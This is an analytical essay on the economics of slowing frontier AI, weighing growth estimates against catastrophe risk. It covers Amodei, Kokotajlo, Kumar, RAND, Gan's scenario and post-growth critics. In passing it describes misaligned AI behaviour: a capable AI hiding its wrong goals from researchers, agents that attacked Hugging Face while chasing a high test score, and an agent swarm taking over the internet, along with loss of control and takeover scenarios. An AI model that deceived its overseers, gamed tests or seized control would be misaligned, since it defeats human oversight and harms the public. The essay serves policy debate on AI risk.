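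The strongest objection is that the dependence may not last. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July to stop distilling other companies' models because imitation could help ByteDance catch up but never overtake them. ByteDance has fallen further behind as a result, but it can absorb the setback. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that American chip restrictions also give Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips. For now, domestic chips are scarce. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* puts rented foreign computing power at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at another fifth, and reports that only a fifth of one Chinese company's advanced memory output is usable. It would be safer to count on this shortage for a slowdown of a year or two than for one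 of ten years.

A lead in models may also be the wrong thing to protect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China plans to accept weaker models and win by putting them to use faster, in factories, robots and weapons. On that view, a lead of a few months matters less than how quickly each country adopts the models it has, and a pause on new models need not slow adoption.

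Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. On a recent trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead first, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough.

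## How are the estimates used for and against slowing AI?

Public arguments about slowing AI usually rest on one striking number, such as a trillion dollars, an extra year or 85 percent growth. Most of these numbers are defensible, but whether they support a policy depends on what the slowdown would change and what the numbers leave out.

### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a point

In June 2026 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued against slowing AI using Clancy's estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of economic growth for one year is worth about $1.2 trillion to Americans. If slowing AI lowers growth, as the argument assumes, even a mild slowdown looks very expensive.

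The estimate supports this conclusion only if the lost growth never comes back. Clancy counts an extra $90 per person every year for 25 years. If a slowdown postpones the gain by one year, Americans lose the $90 once, a total of $31 billion instead of $765 billion. Only the 0.9 percent or so of Americans who die during that year miss out on longer lives, so the health loss falls from $479 billion to about $4 billion. The slowdown therefore costs $1.2 trillion if the loss is permanent and about $35 billion if the economy catches up a year later.

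If AI raises the growth rate for good, the gap opened by a delay never closes. AI could be closer to this case or to one in which the gap eventually closes.

Clancy's calculation also leaves out the risk of catastrophe, because he was valuing progress in general. If American lives are again valued at $10 million each, a slowdown that costs $1.2 trillion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.035 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,800. If a harsher policy cut growth by two percentage points for a year, Clancy's method would put the cost at about $24 trillion, and the policy would have to lower the risk by about 0.7 points to break even. A badly designed slowdown could raise the risk instead, in which case its opponents would be right regardless of its cost.

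Some opponents make the stronger argument that AI will eventually supply nearly all growth, and that pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison gives them limited support, because electricity spread over decades and, as Jones points out, did not seem to change the long-run growth rate of the US economy. A year's pause in 1880 would have delayed a slow rise in the level of output. Pausing AI would lose much more output only if AI affects growth in a way that electricity did not.

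### Kumar and the gap between capability and value

Ravi Kumar, chief executive of Cognizant, an IT services company that installs AI for other businesses, opposed a slowdown in his TIME essay *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). The estimate that matters most for his customers is how much they would lose if models improved more slowly, and his remarks a few months earlier suggest that the early losses would be small.

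In June, Kumar said the value companies get from AI is "way below the capability" of the systems, according to The New Indian Express' *AI investment outpacing business outcomes*. He estimated that investors had already put about $1 trillion into AI infrastructure and might add $6 trillion to $7 trillion by 2030. In Rediff's *Cognizant CEO Warns Of AI Spending Trap* (2026), he blamed part of the gap on a fear of missing out that had led firms to pay for heavy use of AI without linking it to results. If he is right, most firms are short of the skills and planning needed to use the models they have, and a year without better models would do them little harm at first.

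Kumar's remarks are compatible with opposing a slowdown if better models would close the gap themselves, for instance because firms need less preparation to use them, or if investors would stop paying for data centres once progress slowed. Nobody has good estimates for either effect. Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a September post on an online forum, how much growth would be lost in one year, or in five, if developers stopped training frontier models but everyone could still fine-tune the existing ones, build better software around them and reorganise companies to use them. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of this question.

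Kumar has commercial reasons both for and against slowing AI. Cognizant sells help with closing the gap, and there would still be plenty of that work if frontier progress slowed. But Kumar also thinks the revenue of frontier AI companies could reach a trillion dollars within four years, and that part of it will pass through firms like his.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on developers using the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He also assumes that today's models are worth studying. He compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

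Amodei gives no figure for the reduction in risk. In Gan's scenario, an immediate 12-month pause with extra safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. But Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk. His result therefore shows that Amodei's claim is consistent with what some worried experts already believe, but it is not independent evidence for the claim.

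Others who want a slowdown doubt that a year or two is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the safety work will probably take more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. His main reason is that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't simply test for the problem and fix it. If that is true, safety knowledge won't build up at the steady monthly rate that Gan assumes. Kokotajlo thinks a few years might be enough if researchers first get trustworthy AIs to help.

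AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections to slowing, the argument that safety work is best done just before developers build a dangerous system, so an early delay achieves little. Amodei agrees that this applied in 2023. He and his critics therefore differ mainly over whether dangerous systems are now close enough for a delay to help.

His argument is weaker if it rests on damage short of extinction. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) argues for slowing without relying on extinction, because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. The most concrete harm in Amodei's essay is a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the damage would be $500 billion and a one-year delay to a 10 percent gain in output costs $3.1 trillion. Preventing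 the attack for certain would then justify a delay of about two months. If the attack had a 10 percent chance of happening, preventing it would justify six days. Justifying a full year would take larger damage, and Amodei expects the scale of possible damage to keep growing.

The measures Amodei has proposed so far would delay AI by much less than a year or two. Lifland estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days between models would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If free cognitive work would raise output by 19 percent, as Jones and Tonetti calculate, that delay would cost $1.7 trillion to $2.5 trillion. Cutting the risk of extinction by just 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points would justify that cost, but the waits can't deliver the large reduction in risk that Amodei promises from a longer delay.

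In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei described the cost of safety as 9 percent annual growth instead of 10. After ten years, the slower economy would be about 9 percent smaller, or roughly a year behind. Given Jones's value for a year of life, people at the end of that decade should accept this loss if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1.3 percentage points when γ is 1, or 0.6 points when γ is 2. The loss would grow if the slower growth continued, and after 40 years the economy would be 31 percent smaller and nearly four years behind.

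Amodei's argument also depends on the delay actually happening. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to his use of SALT, the Cold War talks on limiting missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre that trains a new model looks the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. The article points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because no one could detect them from a distance. Kokotajlo is more optimistic, because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. He estimates that monitoring equipment would add at most 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers still have to build and test much of that equipment.

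### Growth during a pause

Supporters of a pause often say today's AI is good enough to keep economies growing for years. Semafor's columnist made this point when discussing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a joint slowdown by the United States and China. Kokotajlo thinks even if AI progress stopped completely, companies would spend the next 20 years finding uses for existing models, with effects on the scale of the internet.

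Even if AI models were frozen, they could plausibly have an effect on the scale of the internet, so a pause need not mean stagnation. But US income grew by about 2 percent a year while the internet spread, as before, so another technology on that scale could mean two more decades of ordinary growth. The economic cost of a pause is the difference between that future and one with better models, and Kokotajlo expects that difference to be enormous. Some supporters of slowing expect growth above 5 percent a year even with frozen models, because engineers would keep adapting them to robots. Opponents reply that robots also need chips for training and simulation, and that limits on computing power would make those chips scarce.

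The plan itself includes much faster growth, about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, which today's models don't produce. In the scenario, AI improves gradually until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts in nearly every profession and governments halt its progress. Companies can then add artificial workers as fast as they can build chips and robots, and Kokotajlo expects the number of these workers to double once or twice a year. Governments eventually limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping robots and computing power.

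Five years of 85 percent growth would make the economy 22 times as large. By the weak-links formula with σ at 0.5, AI would have to make about 95 percent of output free to do that, so the forecast depends on robots that can do nearly all physical work. (The heavy investment in new machines that the plan assumes would lower the share.) It also depends on AI at about the level where Gan's dangerous period ends. Someone who wants to pause now to avoid those dangers therefore can't use the plan's growth as evidence that a pause would cost little.

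The AI Futures Project has a better argument for its plan, which compares the lives saved by reducing risk with those lost to delay. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not if the race continues, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15 percent. Lowering the risk from 50 to 15 percent would save 2.8 billion of today's 8 billion people on average. The plan delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would lead to about 310 million deaths, probably fewer, since expert-level AI would bring some of the cures earlier. On these numbers the plan is clearly worthwhile. For someone who puts the risk of racing at 20 percent, the plan would save 400 million people, which is close to the number lost to delay. The group gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5 to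 20 percent chance of happening.

### Could a slower frontier speed up adoption?

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) supports pacing for a reason that should appeal to opponents of a slowdown. It argues that useful adoption goes faster when the frontier moves more slowly, because firms that put off projects in expectation of a much better model soon would have less reason to wait.

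How much faster adoption would have to be is easy to calculate. If a slowdown delays the gains from new models by D years, it costs nothing overall when the gains from existing models arrive earlier by

D × (gains from new models ÷ gains from existing models)

If new models account for a quarter of AI's near-term value, as in McCluskey's low case, each year of delay has to bring the benefits of existing models forward by four months to break even. If they account for half, his central assumption, the benefits have to come a full year sooner. At 80 percent, they have to come four years sooner, which is hardly possible when most firms are only beginning to use AI.

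Kumar's account suggests that cost holds firms back from adopting AI at least as much as the wait for better models. Rediff reports that many companies have used up their annual AI budgets early without a significant change in productivity, and that Uber has limited its spending on AI coding tools. A slowdown would help adoption if developers moved computing power from research to serving customers and prices fell. But in Gan's model, using the freed computing power this way produces less than a quarter of the safety that a pause with more safety research does.

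Slowing AI could also speed up progress over the long run if it prevented an accident and the ban that might follow. On average, a three-month wait saves at least as much time as it takes if it lowers the chance of a later two-year ban by at least 12.5 percentage points. This argument is separate from the one about adoption, and it depends on a political forecast that no growth model includes.

### Economists who reject growth as the measure

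O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that lost output is the wrong thing to count. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. Its members argue that economic activity uses up energy and materials, and that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. They want economies to meet several thresholds at once, such as enough health care and a stable climate, without maximizing any single measure.

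For AI, this would mean caps on the energy or computing power it uses, and public or non-profit ownership of the leading laboratories. O'Neill and colleagues also prefer AI tools that people operate to agents that act on their own. In RAND's simulation, the economy grows by 2.0 percent a year with tools and by 4.6 percent in the median run with agents, which gives a rough estimate of the growth lost by choosing tools. O'Neill and colleagues would have good reason to reject this estimate, because RAND assumes that the agents are safe and they object that agents may not be.

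The post-growth view of income corresponds to a high γ in the standard models. In Jones's model, a planner with a γ of 3 switches the AI off after consumption has risen by only 27 percent. So the standard models already imply that anyone who holds the post-growth view should accept little risk of catastrophe to get richer.

The rest of the argument is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues warn that a growth-oriented economy would train AI to pursue endless growth at humanity's expense. They offer little evidence for this, and companies train models on particular tasks, not on GDP. Kokotajlo guesses that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were obsessed with getting a high test score. Competition for profit is a more convincing way the economic system could create danger, because it gives laboratories in a race a reason to cut back on safety.

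O'Neill and colleagues also raise a loss that growth estimates leave out. Across 417 occupations, they found that the jobs most exposed to automation in 2013 data tended to be less satisfying. In 2023 data, which cover language models, that pattern weakens or even reverses, and teachers and therapists are among those exposed. Some of the extra output from AI would therefore come from taking over work that people value. GDP doesn't subtract the loss of that work, or the environmental damage from producing more.

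The main reply is that delay would harm poor and sick people. O'Neill and colleagues direct their criticism at rich countries and acknowledge that billions of people can't meet their essential needs, but delaying frontier AI would affect those people too. In Latham-Proença's model, each year of delay costs people in poor countries 17 months' income if AI brings full automation. With a high γ, more than nine tenths of the lost wellbeing falls on poor countries, and late cures matter more relative to lost income. The post-growth view of income is thus a reason to care less about growth in the United States and more about growth in Malawi.

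O'Neill and colleagues would answer that the obstacles are mostly political. They point out that renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels, yet countries still burn them. They also expect non-agentic AI to help with medical research, as AlphaFold has with protein structures. Politics may be the main obstacle when existing remedies fail to reach people, but the argument is much weaker for diseases that no one can yet cure, where the question is how much slower research would be without agents.

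### Mistakes on both sides

Opponents of a slowdown often treat postponed gains as lost, as in the argument from Clancy's figure when it leaves out later catch-up. Sometimes they are right. The computer scientist David Krueger told The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that he wants an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development. If it never ended, the gains that depend on better models would be lost permanently, and supporters would have to defend that much larger loss.

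Supporters of slowing make the same mistake when they count a postponed catastrophe as a prevented one. Suppose AI carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and a one-year pause only delays the danger by a year. Each American gains a fifth of a year of life on average. At $282,000 per year of life, that is worth about $19 trillion for the country, more than the $3.1 trillion cost of postponing a 10 percent gain in output. But preventing the catastrophe would be worth $680 trillion, about 35 times as much as postponing it.

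Both sides also count only output when that helps their case. Opponents of slowing cite growth and leave out the risk of catastrophe. Supporters who say that existing models can keep the economy growing leave out medicine, where the benefit may depend on models that don't exist yet. A one-year delay to new cures could lead to millions of deaths, even if GDP held up. Plan A's growth figures come with a forecast that only 8 percent of Americans will have paid work by 2036 or 2037. GDP doesn't show how income is divided, and whether the other 92 percent do well depends on government payments.

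It is also a mistake to assume that a pause alone makes AI safer. In response to its security incidents, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and, according to The Indian Express, also tightened controls on its research environments. Some opponents of a slowdown assume instead that it would add nothing to what companies already do. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that AI companies have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and points out that Meta delayed an AI agent over safety concerns. Companies do have an incentive to prevent accidents that would cost them money, but it covers only their own losses, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

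The hardest mistake to notice is combining a growth estimate for one kind of AI with a risk estimate for another. Acemoglu's projection, which implies that a one-year delay costs $0.2 trillion, describes AI that affects 5 percent of tasks. The AI researchers who gave a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction in surveys were thinking of something far more powerful. Combining the two makes almost any delay look worthwhile. RAND's median run does include such powerful AI, and in it the economy grows by 4.6 percent a year. With impatience at 1 percent a year, a one-year delay then costs about $14 trillion if γ is 2 and $80 trillion if γ is 1. The cut in extinction risk needed to justify the delay rises from 0.006 percentage points under Acemoglu's projection to 0.4 or 2.3.

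Opponents of slowing AI can make the opposite error by counting the growth from very powerful AI but only the risks of today's chatbots. Korinek and colleagues describe their extreme scenario, with output 32 percent higher by 2030, as far outside most economists' estimates. They compare it with work on human-level AI, including *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, which ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Anyone who quotes the 32 percent as the output lost by slowing down should explain why that growth is likely but neither of those outcomes is.
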